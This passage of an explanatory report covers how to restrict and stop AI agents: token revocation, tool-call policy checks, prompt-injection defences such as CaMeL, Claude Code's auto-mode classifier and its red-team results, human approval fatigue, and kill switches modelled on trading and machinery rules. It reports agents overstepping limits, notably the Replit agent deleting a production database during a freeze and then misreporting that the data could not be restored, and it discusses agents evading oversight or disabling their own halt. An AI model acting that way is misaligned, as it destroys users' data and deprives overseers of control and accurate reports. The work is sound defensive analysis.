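Neither approach yet gives companies a common way to verify a long delegation chain. *AI Identity* points out that OAuth assumes a person consents on the spot and one program hands over to one service, once. The review found no widely deployed token format with a delegation chain that a service can verify cryptographically, and it described AIMS, an IETF draft, as still at an early stage. It adds that a project on software and AI identity at NIST, the US standards agency, also identifies the lack of such a format as an obstacle to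 adoption by companies.

Two further IETF drafts address parts of the problem. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that RFC 8693 lacks common rules for preserving and validating a chain of actors across several exchanges. It proposes six profiles, which differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses inconsistencies in how different types of token record who acts for whom. Neither draft is a standard. Unless renewed, the first expires on 17 December 2026 and the second on 1 November 2026.

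*Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes current methods such as OAuth as adequate for agents that work within one organisation while the user is present. It describes them as inadequate for agents that work across companies, continue for days after the original request, or serve several people at once. For example, a finance director might let an agent answer questions in a group chat. The agent can read salaries because the director can, so it may disclose them to colleagues who are not allowed to see them. The token is valid and has the correct scope, but OAuth has no standard way to limit the agent's answers to what everyone in the chat may see.

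### How long a revoked token keeps working

Revoking a credential means withdrawing it before it expires. This does not always take effect at once, because the IETF's profile for access tokens (2021) allows a service to check a token's signature and expiry time itself, without asking the issuer each time. If Weber revokes the agent's access at 9:10, a credit server that checks tokens this way will continue to accept a token valid until 10:05.

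The maximum number of calls an agent can make after revocation is its call rate multiplied by the token's remaining lifetime. At 2 calls a second, an agent with a new 60-minute token can make up to 2 × 3,600 = 7,200 more calls. If revocation comes at a random moment in the token's life, the average is half that.

| Token lifetime | Most calls after revocation | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 7,200 | 3,600 |
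| 5 minutes | 600 | 300 |
| 1 minute | 120 | 60 |

These figures assume that the authorization server does not renew the token. They also cover only one token, so ten sub-agents, each with its own five-minute token, could together make 6,000 more calls at the same rate.

Sub-agents cause a second problem. Under RFC 8693, exchanging one token for another does not closely link the two, and revoking the old token does not automatically revoke the new one. If the loan agent exchanges a five-minute token for a 60-minute one, the new token still works after the first expires. The bank should therefore configure its server never to issue a token that outlives the one exchanged for it and, where possible, to revoke the new token when the old one is revoked.

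A service can avoid most of the delay by checking the token with the issuer at every call. But a thousand agents each making 2 calls a second would add 2,000 queries a second, and the agents' work would stop if the issuer's server failed. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a compromise in which the issuer sends services a message when it revokes access. This works quickly if every service receives the message and acts on it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* nevertheless calls revocation largely unsolved for chains of tokens that agents have restricted offline.

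The paper therefore suggests limiting a credential by number of operations as well as by time. An agent with permission for 100 reads can make at most 100 reads, however late the revocation arrives. Enforcing this limit requires counting operations, which is easy for a single server and harder when several services accept the same credential.

A rate limit reduces the damage in a similar way. Suppose the provider allows at most 50 wrong letters to go out after a revocation. At 2 letters a second, the token could last at most 25 seconds. If the mail server accepts no more than 10 letters a minute from the agent, a five-minute token meets the same target. The rate limit also reduces the number of wrong letters sent before anyone notices the fault. Revocation does not by itself end the agent's process or its scheduled jobs, so it is only one part of a stop function.

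### Rules at the tool call

A token with the scope "send letters" permits a letter with the wrong person's data as well as a correct one. For finer limits, the provider puts software between the model and the tools to check each tool call against a set of rules before carrying it out. The simplest rule is an allow-list of tools. Other rules limit the arguments of a call, such as the recipient's address, or amounts, rates and hours of operation.

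South and colleagues would have the agent book travel through a service that stores the traveller's card and enforces his spending limit, rather than have him paste his card number into the agent's context and ask it to stay below 500 euros. The agent never sees the card number, and the service rejects a 900-euro purchase even if the agent has misunderstood the budget or been manipulated by a website.

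South and colleagues recommend starting with limits on resources, such as files, databases and web addresses, because software can list and check them unambiguously. Tasks are harder to define. "Prepare a financial report" could involve many different actions, and a complete set of rules for it would be long and would need rewriting for each new system. A language model can translate an instruction such as "work on project Alpha but stay out of the finance folders" into formal rules, which the user then reviews. The software then enforces the approved rules, however the agent interprets the original instruction.

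Many rules depend on what the agent has already done, because harmless steps such as reading a credit record and sending an email can together leak data. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose checking each action against the agent's whole path, the sequence of steps up to that point. They write a rule as a function

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where A is the agent's identity, P the path so far, s* the action it proposes, and Σ a record shared by all the company's agents. The result is meant to be the probability that the action would break the rule. An ordinary access list uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, and always returns 0 or 1.

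One of their rules concerns data leaks. If the bank rates the sensitivity of data from 0 to 10 and the loan agent has read data rated 7, the rule returns 0.7 when the agent tries to send an email outside the bank. The same email would score 0 if the agent had read only public data. The shared record Σ matters when a bank must keep its advisers apart from its traders. An advisory agent might read about a secret merger and then give a trading agent a task. Each agent may stay within its own permissions, so the bank can detect the breach only by looking at both.

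The checkpoint combines the results of all the rules into one score:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

The score determines whether the action goes ahead, is paused, perhaps for a person's approval, or is blocked, which ends the task. Ten rules that each return 0.1 produce a score of 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65, so together they could block an action that no single rule would block. The formula gives a true probability only if the rules are independent. Two rules that react to the same suspicious email would count it twice.

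Kaptein and colleagues propose a design but report no experiments, and two of them work for Kyvvu, a company that develops such a system. They acknowledge that current systems produce severity ratings, not tested probabilities. They describe their checkpoint as a way to carry out Article 9's risk management during operation. The checkpoint can supply logs and enforce measures, but their "risk budget" limits violations of a company's own policies rather than harm to people, so a company could stay within budget while its loan agent treats applicants unfairly.

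Enforcing limits can make an agent somewhat less useful, and Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues measured this loss in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In their system, CaMeL, one language model turns the user's request into a short program before it sees any outside data. A second model reads emails and documents but cannot call tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against fixed rules. For instance, it blocks the agent from sending a confidential file to an address taken from a stranger's email.

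The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with malicious instructions hidden in the data. With CaMeL, the agent solved 77% of the tasks with provable security against attacks that its rules cover. An undefended agent solved 84% with no such guarantee. Losing seven percentage points seems acceptable where a wrong email would expose someone's finances. The guarantee does not cover what the text says, so a hidden instruction could still distort a summary that the user then believes.

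Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, has an "auto mode" in which a second language model, the classifier, judges whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the content of the files it has read. The agent therefore cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, and hidden text in a file does not reach the classifier directly. When the agent delegates work, the classifier checks the task before the sub-agent starts. Without this step, the sub-agent's own monitor would mistake an unauthorised task for a request from the user.

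Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an attack test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside company. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with instructions to steal data or commit fraud hidden in what the agent read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average when Claude ran without the extra safeguards, so the test is weak evidence of how much the classifier helped. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative, because its attack success rate was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's own automatic review. Anthropic gives no task completion rates for this test, so the results don't show how much useful work the checks prevented.

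The classifier also makes mistakes when nobody is attacking. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A fixed rule against overwriting history would have caught that case, but it would also have blocked users who wanted to overwrite it.

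A checkpoint works only if the agent cannot bypass it. An agent that can write and run programs might call a database directly instead of using the approved tool, so the provider has to run those programs in an environment with no other connections. The provider also has to decide what happens when the checkpoint fails. Kaptein and colleagues hold that, where the law requires the controls, the only acceptable default is to block all actions.

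### Holding actions for a person

A rule can also hold an action until someone approves it. This makes most sense for actions that are hard to undo, affect other people or go beyond what the user clearly asked for. The groups of actions Anthropic's classifier blocks by default are a useful starting point: destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, acting on untrusted sources, and bypassing reviews or changing things that belong to others. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code. The agent listed the versions on the shared server, picked out those matching a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on his own computer, and asking him first would have settled this.

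The Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) standard lets a system send an approval request to a person's phone, with a message about the action, so the person doesn't have to be at the computer. The agent can continue with other work while it waits. For the loan agent, the bank might hold every rejection of an applicant whose score is close to the threshold and let clear approvals go out automatically.

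An agent can act too often for a person to approve each action. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes an agent that adjusts an advertising budget through hundreds of calls within seconds. Someone asked to confirm each call would soon stop reading the requests, so the paper recommends approving a budget and a list of targets in advance. South and colleagues warn of the same "prompt fatigue".

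Anthropic has published figures on how Claude Code users respond to permission prompts. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to its earlier article, and 97% according to the one from August 2026. Most of the commands were probably safe, so these rates do not prove that people approve by habit. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, which suggests that they pay more attention to a whole plan than to a single command. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

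A controlled experiment offers better evidence of habit. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, regardless of session length.

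The testers rejected only six commands that the classifier would have allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have blocked 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. A routine human check after an automatic one may add much less protection than a reader of the risk file would expect.

The experiment probably exaggerates the problem somewhat, since the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells the product and had decided to make auto mode the default. Its comparison of real sessions supports the same conclusion, but the evidence is weaker because users chose the mode themselves and the tasks may have differed. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly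 requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which real customers use.

For Article 9, an approval step is a measure whose effect the provider can test. The lending company could mix harmless test letters containing obvious errors with the real ones held for approval, then count how many test letters the officers reject. If they catch one in seven, as in Anthropic's experiment, about 86% of the original risk remains. Holding 20 letters a day instead of 600 would probably improve their checking more than reminding them to concentrate.

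### The Replit deletion and the Kiro outage

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, an online programming platform. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody should change the software, and told the agent not to make changes without his permission. The agent nevertheless deleted the production database, which contained records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it.

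The freeze was only an instruction in the agent's context and did not change the agent's access to the database. Replit could have enforced it by limiting the agent's credential to a test copy or making the production database read-only during the freeze. After the deletion, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from production databases. He also promised a mode in which the agent could plan and discuss without changing any code. Both measures restrict what the agent can do, whether or not it follows instructions.

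In the case of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, software did enforce the permissions. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. According to the newspaper's sources, engineers had let the agent make changes, and it had decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on.

Amazon disputed this account and attributed the outage to user error, namely misconfigured access controls. It said that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected, and that by default Kiro requests authorisation before acting. It also said that the outage affected only a tool customers use to analyse their costs, in one region in mainland China. Afterwards, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

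Amazon's explanation does not clear the agent as fully as the company suggests. A person with excessive permissions may never use them because he knows which system to leave alone, but an agent with his permissions can use any of them to pursue its goal. A separate, narrower credential for the agent would have protected the environment even if the engineer's access had been too broad. A stop button would not have been much use in either case, because someone would have had to press it between the command and the deletion.

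### Harm within the limits

Even when limits are well enforced, an agent can cause harm through a series of permitted actions. The customer-service agent may pay refunds of up to 50 euros, twenty times a day. If fraudsters learn how to persuade it, it can pay out 1,000 euros a day, or 30,000 in a month, without breaking a rule. A monthly cap would reduce the loss, but someone has to anticipate the need for it, and legitimate refunds alone may reach it.

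Rules about paths can do more, but they too cover only combinations that someone has anticipated. The bank can forbid an agent to send external emails after it has read credit records. It will have more trouble if the agent writes a summary into a shared file and another agent later sends it to a supplier. The rule catches this only if the shared record follows the data from the file to the second agent. Kaptein and colleagues say that what a company should pass on between an agent and its sub-agent is still an unsolved problem. They also assume that agents do not plan around the rules. They consider this reasonable for current agents but expect that an agent with a long memory and access to its own scores could learn to stay below every threshold.

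Some harm, such as a bank's loan agent being biased against one district, shows only across many decisions, so blocking a particular rejection would be arbitrary. The bank has to compare rejection rates over weeks, and if it finds a pattern, it must be able to take the agent out of service even if every token is valid and every tool call is within the rules.

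## The kill function in algorithmic trading and the Knight Capital loss

Article 9 of the AI Act leaves providers to work out which limits and stops an agent needs. EU securities law is more specific. It lists the limits firms must set on computerised trading, gives a deadline for alerts, and requires firms to be able to cancel their orders in an emergency. Trading programs pose the same basic problem as agents, because they act faster than a person can follow. In 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million after a faulty program traded for about 45 minutes.

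In algorithmic trading, a computer program determines at least one feature of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, explains in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that trading remains algorithmic even if a trader must approve each order before it goes out. ESMA adds that AI used for algorithmic trading does not currently count as high-risk under the AI Act, although the list of high-risk uses is open to annual review. An AI trading agent therefore needs a kill function under securities law but no risk management system under Article 9. Article 9 does require such a system for a hiring agent, which the securities rules on kill functions do not cover.

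### The EU rules on cancelling, limiting and monitoring orders

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) supplements MiFID II, the EU's main directive on securities markets. Under Article 12, headed "Kill functionality", a firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues it is connected to. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, trading desk or client, is responsible for each order. Without that information, it could stop a faulty algorithm's orders only by cancelling all its other orders too.

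The kill function withdraws orders still waiting at an exchange, but it cannot reverse a completed trade, and Article 12 does not itself require the firm to stop the program from sending new orders. Shutting down the program falls under Article 14, on business continuity. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016 supplementing Directive 2014/65/EU* (2016), the same regulation as adopted before it had a number, requires firms to have arrangements for shutting down an algorithm, a policy on when to use the kill function, and a way to manage the orders and positions left over. A firm must be able to shut down its system "without creating disorderly trading conditions", which resembles the AI Act's halt "in a safe state". If a program buys shares and then sells a contract that protects the firm against a fall in their price, halting it between the two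 steps would leave the firm exposed to that fall.

Article 15 requires controls that act before an order reaches the market:

| Control | What it does |
|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks or cancels orders outside a set price range |
| Maximum order value | Blocks an order worth an unusually large sum |
| Maximum order volume | Blocks an order of unusually large size |
| Maximum message limit | Prevents the firm from sending too many new orders, changes and cancellations |
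| Execution throttle | Disables the system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee re-enables it |

These are all enforced limits, but the regulation gives no figures for them, so each firm sets its own based on its capital, strategy and risk tolerance. The firm must also automatically block or cancel orders that could breach its own risk thresholds and, where appropriate, apply such controls to its total exposure. ESMA expects that traders cannot override these blocks by themselves or get round them by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. An AI agent could evade a 50-euro refund limit in the same way, by paying an 80-euro refund in two parts.

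Cancellations count towards the message limit, so a limit set too low could obstruct the kill function. A firm has to test the two together.

Under Article 16, a firm must monitor its algorithmic trading in real time whenever it is sending orders. Either the trader in charge of the algorithm or a risk control function that doesn't report to the trader may do this. The monitoring system must generate alerts within five seconds of the event. Staff have no fixed deadline for responding, but the firm needs a process for taking remedial action "as soon as possible", which may include an orderly withdrawal from the market. The firm must also test its communication channels so that employees with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency.

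### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order by the US securities regulator, the SEC, describes the firm's failure. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

The fault was in SMARS, the program that sent Knight's orders to the market. SMARS received a "parent" order from another part of the system and divided it into smaller "child" orders. An order for 1,000 shares might go out as ten orders for 100 shares each. The program therefore had to stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete.

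An old function called Power Peg used to keep this count itself. Knight stopped using the function in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight's programmers moved the counter earlier in the code and did not retest Power Peg. After that, activating it would start a stream of child orders with nothing to end it.

In July 2012, Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, due to begin on 1 August. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on its eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

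The first signs were emails that an internal system began sending at about 8:01 on 1 August. They mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled", and Knight employees had received 97 of them by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they arrived.

After the market opened, seven servers processed the new orders correctly. The eighth activated Power Peg and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. SMARS generated 4 million executions from 212 parent orders in about 45 minutes, covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight unintentionally ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks. In another 74 stocks, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back.

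Senior employees saw the positions growing when the market opened. The positions appeared in an account that combined several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where they came from. Knight's main monitoring tool, PMON, sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so its users had to remember them. It also lagged when trading was heavy. The EU regulation now requires annual stress tests of trading systems and their controls at twice the highest volume of the previous six months, which might have exposed the delay.

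Knight's technology team looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Returning to the previous version is a common response when a new release fails, but the orders still carried the reused flag, which triggered Power Peg in the old code on those servers too. Disconnecting SMARS from the market would not have required understanding the cause. The SEC found that Knight had needed clear guidance for its technology staff on when to do this.

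Knight had also missed earlier chances to find the weakness. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using data from a disaster test after the test ended, which cost Knight nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Its compliance review had largely listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. A provider could make the same mistake under Article 9 by starting its risk file from its existing measures instead of the harm its agent could do.

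Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) brought under its market access rule. The law already covered Knight's problem, since the rule required brokers to automatically block orders that exceeded pre-set capital thresholds.

### Calculating the actions after a fault

The number of actions a faulty system takes before someone halts it can be estimated as follows:

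actions after a fault = action rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to halt)

The time to detect runs from the first wrong action until a person or a monitor detects it. The time to decide includes finding someone with authority and, often, arguing about the cause. The time to halt runs from the command to the last action.

Knight made 4 million executions in 45 minutes, an average of about 1,480 a second. The positions it bought and sold added up to $6.65 billion, so they grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. Senior employees noticed the positions around the opening, so most of the 45 minutes probably went on working out what was wrong and what to do about it, though the SEC order does not divide the time into detection, decision and halt.

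If Knight had received an alert after five seconds, the limit in the EU regulation, taken a minute to decide and needed another five seconds to disconnect SMARS, its response would have taken 70 seconds. The table compares this with a ten-minute response and with what happened.

| Time from fault to halt | Executions | Positions | Loss, if proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes (actual) | 4,000,000 | $6.65 billion | $460 million |
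| 10 minutes | about 889,000 | $1.5 billion | $102 million |
| 70 seconds | about 104,000 | $172 million | $12 million |

The figures in the last two rows assume a constant rate and are probably too high, because the failed fix may have sped up the trading later on and a smaller position is usually cheaper to close. Even so, a team that responded within 70 seconds could have faced around 100,000 unwanted trades. Cutting the alert time from five seconds to one would have prevented only about 6% of them, while cutting the decision time from a minute to ten seconds would have prevented about 71%. To decide that quickly, a firm needs a rule, written beforehand, that requires an employee to disconnect the system when certain signs appear, even if nobody knows the cause.

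The failed fix also shows that the action rate can change during the response. If Knight's eight servers had shared the orders equally, activating Power Peg on all of them could have raised the rate eightfold, and each second of delay would then have cost eight times as much.

The SEC concluded that including the 97 emails in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the events of that day. The first email arrived 89 minutes before the market opened. If someone had read it and kept SMARS offline, the trades would not have happened, and the time to detect would effectively have been zero.

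Using an Article 12 kill function would have achieved much less than disconnecting SMARS. Knight's loss came from completed trades, and SMARS would have kept sending new orders after the firm cancelled existing ones.

### What a cap on the total position would have changed

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted positions, but no software enforced it. At the average rate, the positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second, after about 1,200 executions. If SMARS had stopped automatically at that point, a loss in the same proportion to the positions would have been roughly $140,000. A $100 million cap would have stopped it after about 41 seconds, with a loss of around $7 million.

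With an enforced cap, the size of the loss no longer depends on how quickly people react. They still have to find the fault, but the position does not grow while they look. Knight already used this method in one of its trading groups, where it automatically shut down certain strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

The cap must apply to the total value of the firm's positions. Knight's purchases and sales nearly balanced in value, so the difference between them was only about $350 million at the end, when the firm held positions worth $6.65 billion. A cap on that difference would have taken effect much too late. The cap must also include orders still waiting at an exchange, which Knight's position limits left out. If the software received each trade report two seconds late, SMARS could have exceeded any cap by about $5 million. The EU regulation addresses this by requiring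 firms to count every order toward their pre-trade limits as soon as they send it.

Limits on single orders would have been little use, because the average execution covered only about 100 shares. Knight had a price limit, but it did not apply to the 212 parent orders because they came in before the market opened and were meant for the exchange's opening auction. Each parent order led to almost 19,000 executions on average, so a check that compared the shares sent out with the shares ordered would have caught the problem almost immediately. ESMA now expects firms to apply volume and value limits to the parent order as well as its child orders, and to check the running total so that a program cannot loop.

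SMARS carried at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, so every false alarm from a tight cap would have held up genuine customer orders. A $2 million limit might have done this often enough for someone to raise it or switch it off. A firm can reduce this problem with a low threshold that warns staff and a higher one that halts the system, similar to the "soft blocks" and "hard blocks" ESMA recommends.

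### What carries over to AI agents

The formula also applies to an AI agent, whose actions may be tool calls, letters or payments. Suppose a bank's loan agent sends ten letters a minute and starts putting the wrong person's data in them. The first applicant complains after 30 minutes, the loan officer needs ten minutes to reach a colleague who may stop the agent, and the halt takes one minute. By then the agent has sent 10 × 41 = 410 wrong letters. Noticing the fault after 15 minutes would have prevented 150 of them, compared with five for a stop button that works twice as fast. The calculation must also include letters sent by any sub-agents.

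A rule modelled on the execution throttle would limit the damage further. The bank could let the agent send 50 letters and then block it until an officer has checked a sample and re-enabled it. At most 50 wrong letters would go out, no matter when the first complaint came. But at full speed the agent would interrupt the officer every five minutes, and the officer could start approving out of habit, as with frequent permission prompts. A limit just above the normal daily number would cause fewer interruptions but let more wrong letters through.

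Trading firms must be able to trace each order to an algorithm and a person. AI agents also need a similar rule, so that an employee who sees a wrong payment knows which agent to stop. Access tokens that name both the user and the agent would provide this information if the payment system records it.

ESMA also addresses algorithms that a firm buys from or outsources to another company. The firm should have the "unconditional capacity" to suspend or terminate the trading without the other company's consent or intervention. *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a summary by the law firm CMS, says it is increasingly common for unregulated firms to develop and sell such algorithms. Deployers of AI agents are in a similar position when the software runs on the provider's servers, but Article 14 of the AI Act does not state as plainly that their stop function must work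 without the provider's involvement. A bank that buys a loan agent would be wise to require this in the contract.

ESMA warns that many small recalibrations of a trading system that uses AI can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. It says it is good practice to consider retesting when a firm retrains a machine learning component or changes its kill switch logic. ESMA has since made firms' use of AI an EU-wide supervisory priority, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU financial regulator targets AI and tokenisation in new supervision drive* (2026).

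It is harder to cancel all of an AI agent's pending actions at once than all of a trading firm's orders. A trading firm's orders go to a limited number of venues. Each venue keeps a list of the orders still waiting and accepts cancellations, so the firm can cancel them all with one kind of message. An agent's actions pass through mail servers, databases, banks and other companies' websites. Some of these have no way to cancel an action, and no central list shows what is still pending. Stopping an agent therefore takes several measures in different systems.

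A trading firm can also close an unwanted position, though it may lose money doing so. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions, which was ruinous because they were so large, but it could still buy back or sell every share. Closing a position fixes only the firm's own exposure. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's executions made up more than half the volume, and some other investors got worse prices as a result. The bank would have no equivalent way to reverse an email containing someone's credit record.

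An agent's actions also lack a common unit. A trading firm can add up its positions in dollars and cap the total. A loan agent's wrong rejections, disclosed records and deleted files do not add up to one figure, so its provider needs a separate cap for each kind of action. Even a cap of one is too high for an action like the Replit deletion, which the provider can prevent only by withholding access or requiring prior approval.

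## Building a stop function for a software agent

Article 14 of the AI Act mentions a "stop" button and a safe state but does not specify a design for either. Detailed rules for industrial machines cover both. Those rules do not apply to an agent that only sends letters and changes records, but they distinguish between several kinds of stop that are all called a "kill switch". They also limit how far a manufacturer may rely on an emergency stop.

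### Emergency stops on machines

IEC 60204-1, *Safety of machinery* (2016), is an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. It defines three stop categories, which differ in what happens to the power to the actuators (the motors and cylinders that move the machine). The middle column of the table follows a summary by the industrial equipment maker Schneider Electric.

| Category | In a machine | Closest equivalent in an agent |
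|---|---|---|
| 0 | The control cuts the power to the actuators at once | Software blocks every tool call at once |
| 1 | The machine comes to a controlled stop under power, then the control cuts the power | Software completes or undoes the current step, then blocks all tool calls |
| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled stop and the power stays on | Software pauses the loop but leaves the process and its credentials in place |

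According to the manufacturer wenglor's glossary entry *Stop Category*, engineers may use categories 0 and 1 in an emergency, but category 2 only to change the operating mode. Cutting the power at once is not always the quickest way to stop a machine. A heavy saw blade can keep spinning for a while without power, and a powered brake may stop it sooner.

All three stop categories concern power to the actuators, not to the computer that controls them. In an agent, the model and its loop correspond to the control computer, and the tools correspond to the actuators. Ending only the agent's process is therefore like switching off the control computer while the motors keep turning. To do the equivalent of cutting power to the actuators, the provider has to block the agent's tool calls and hold any actions the tools have already queued.

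Pausing the loop is useful when a loan officer wants to check an odd letter before the agent continues. It is a poor response to a data leak, because the agent keeps its access and a software fault or a colleague's click could restart it. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor and maintain the stopped condition wherever a stop leaves the power on.

Under ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), one human action must be enough to trigger an emergency stop, which overrides all other functions and lasts until a person resets it. The reset must not restart the machine. This rule matters for agents because many servers run a supervisor program that automatically restarts any process that ends. If the bank's staff end the loan agent's process, the supervisor may start it again seconds later. The bank therefore needs to store the order to halt outside the agent and have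 the supervisor check it before every start.

The same standard requires a design that lets a person press the stop button without having to weigh the consequences. It also notes that some equipment may have to keep running, such as a magnet holding a workpiece in place. For a loan agent, the equivalents would be the log and the software that protects the applicants' files.

Under both ISO 13850 and the Machinery Regulation, an emergency stop is a backup to other protective measures, and manufacturers may not use it as a substitute for them. The regulation does not require one on machines where it would not reduce the risk, for instance because it would not shorten the stopping time. Similarly, a stop function would do little to reduce the risk from an agent that can delete a database with a single command, so the provider has to restrict the agent's access instead.

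### The layers of an agent's stop

Suppose the loan agent is putting the wrong applicants' data into letters. No single measure would stop the sub-agent it has started on another server, hold back the 200 finished letters in the mail queue, and cancel another batch due to run at 2 a.m.

| Measure | What it halts | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the loop | The agent's next step | The tool call in progress, queued letters, scheduled jobs and sub-agents |
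| End the process | The loop and any tool that runs inside the same process | Work that other programs have accepted, and sub-agents elsewhere |
| Cancel queued and scheduled work | Unsent letters and the two o'clock batch | Sub-agents, which can add new work, and jobs in other companies' systems |
| Stop sub-agents | The loops that the agent started | Any loop missing from the bank's records, and work it has handed on |
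| Revoke credentials | New requests, once each service knows of the revocation | Requests already accepted, and programs that need no credential |
| Block network access | All traffic from the agent's servers | Programs on those servers, and work that outside systems have accepted |

If the bank stops the sub-agents while the main loop is still running, the model may request new ones to finish the task. Pausing the main loop first prevents this. The bank can find the sub-agents only if the software records each one, and the agent that started it, at launch.

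Revoking credentials too early can also obstruct the clean-up. The bank may need access to the mail server to cancel the 200 letters, and if the program that cancels them uses the agent's credential, revocation locks it out too. Giving that program a separate credential solves this. Similarly, a network block should cut the agent off from its tools but leave the connection through which staff control the server and read its logs.

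In an emergency, one command should start all the measures in the table, beginning with a block on tool calls and a hold on the mail queue. If an officer carried them out by hand in the order shown, taking two minutes for each, the mail queue would keep sending for six minutes. At ten letters a minute, 60 more would go out.

Software companies already sell stop functions for AI agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes "Agent Kill Switch" from MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary. The product can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a customer's entire account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims that the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but Axios cites no independent test.

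Logan Kelly, in an article for the competing product Waxell, stresses that the agent's runtime environment should carry out the stop, so that the agent does not have to cooperate. Kelly also prefers a stop that staff use in normal operation to one they use only in emergencies. If the bank shut down its loan agent every evening with the same command, it would test that command about 250 times a year and soon notice if a new tool or sub-agent kept running.

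The agent must also be unable to change the stop function. A coding agent with administrator rights could delete the stored halt order or start a copy of itself elsewhere, perhaps only because it treated the halt as an error blocking its task. The Machinery Regulation forbids a machine from changing its own safety settings if the changes could lead to a hazardous situation. Nannini and colleagues identify oversight evasion learned through reinforcement learning as a specific compliance problem for AI agents. Keeping the stop function outside the agent's permissions reduces this risk, whatever causes the behaviour.

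### Stopping one agent or all of them

ISO 13850 uses the term "span of control" for the section of machinery that an emergency stop halts. A bank similarly has to decide which agents each switch halts. If its only switch halts every agent, including the one that screens payments for fraud, a loan officer who has seen three odd letters will hesitate to use it. Deciding took up most of the delay at Knight Capital, so a narrower switch could save more time than a faster one.

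TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, argues that a general shutdown can do more damage than the incident itself. Large organisations run thousands of connected models and agents, so the article recommends revoking one agent's credentials and its access to particular databases while everything else keeps running. This is a good objection to having only a general shutdown, but not to stop functions overall, since revoking an agent's access is part of a stop function.

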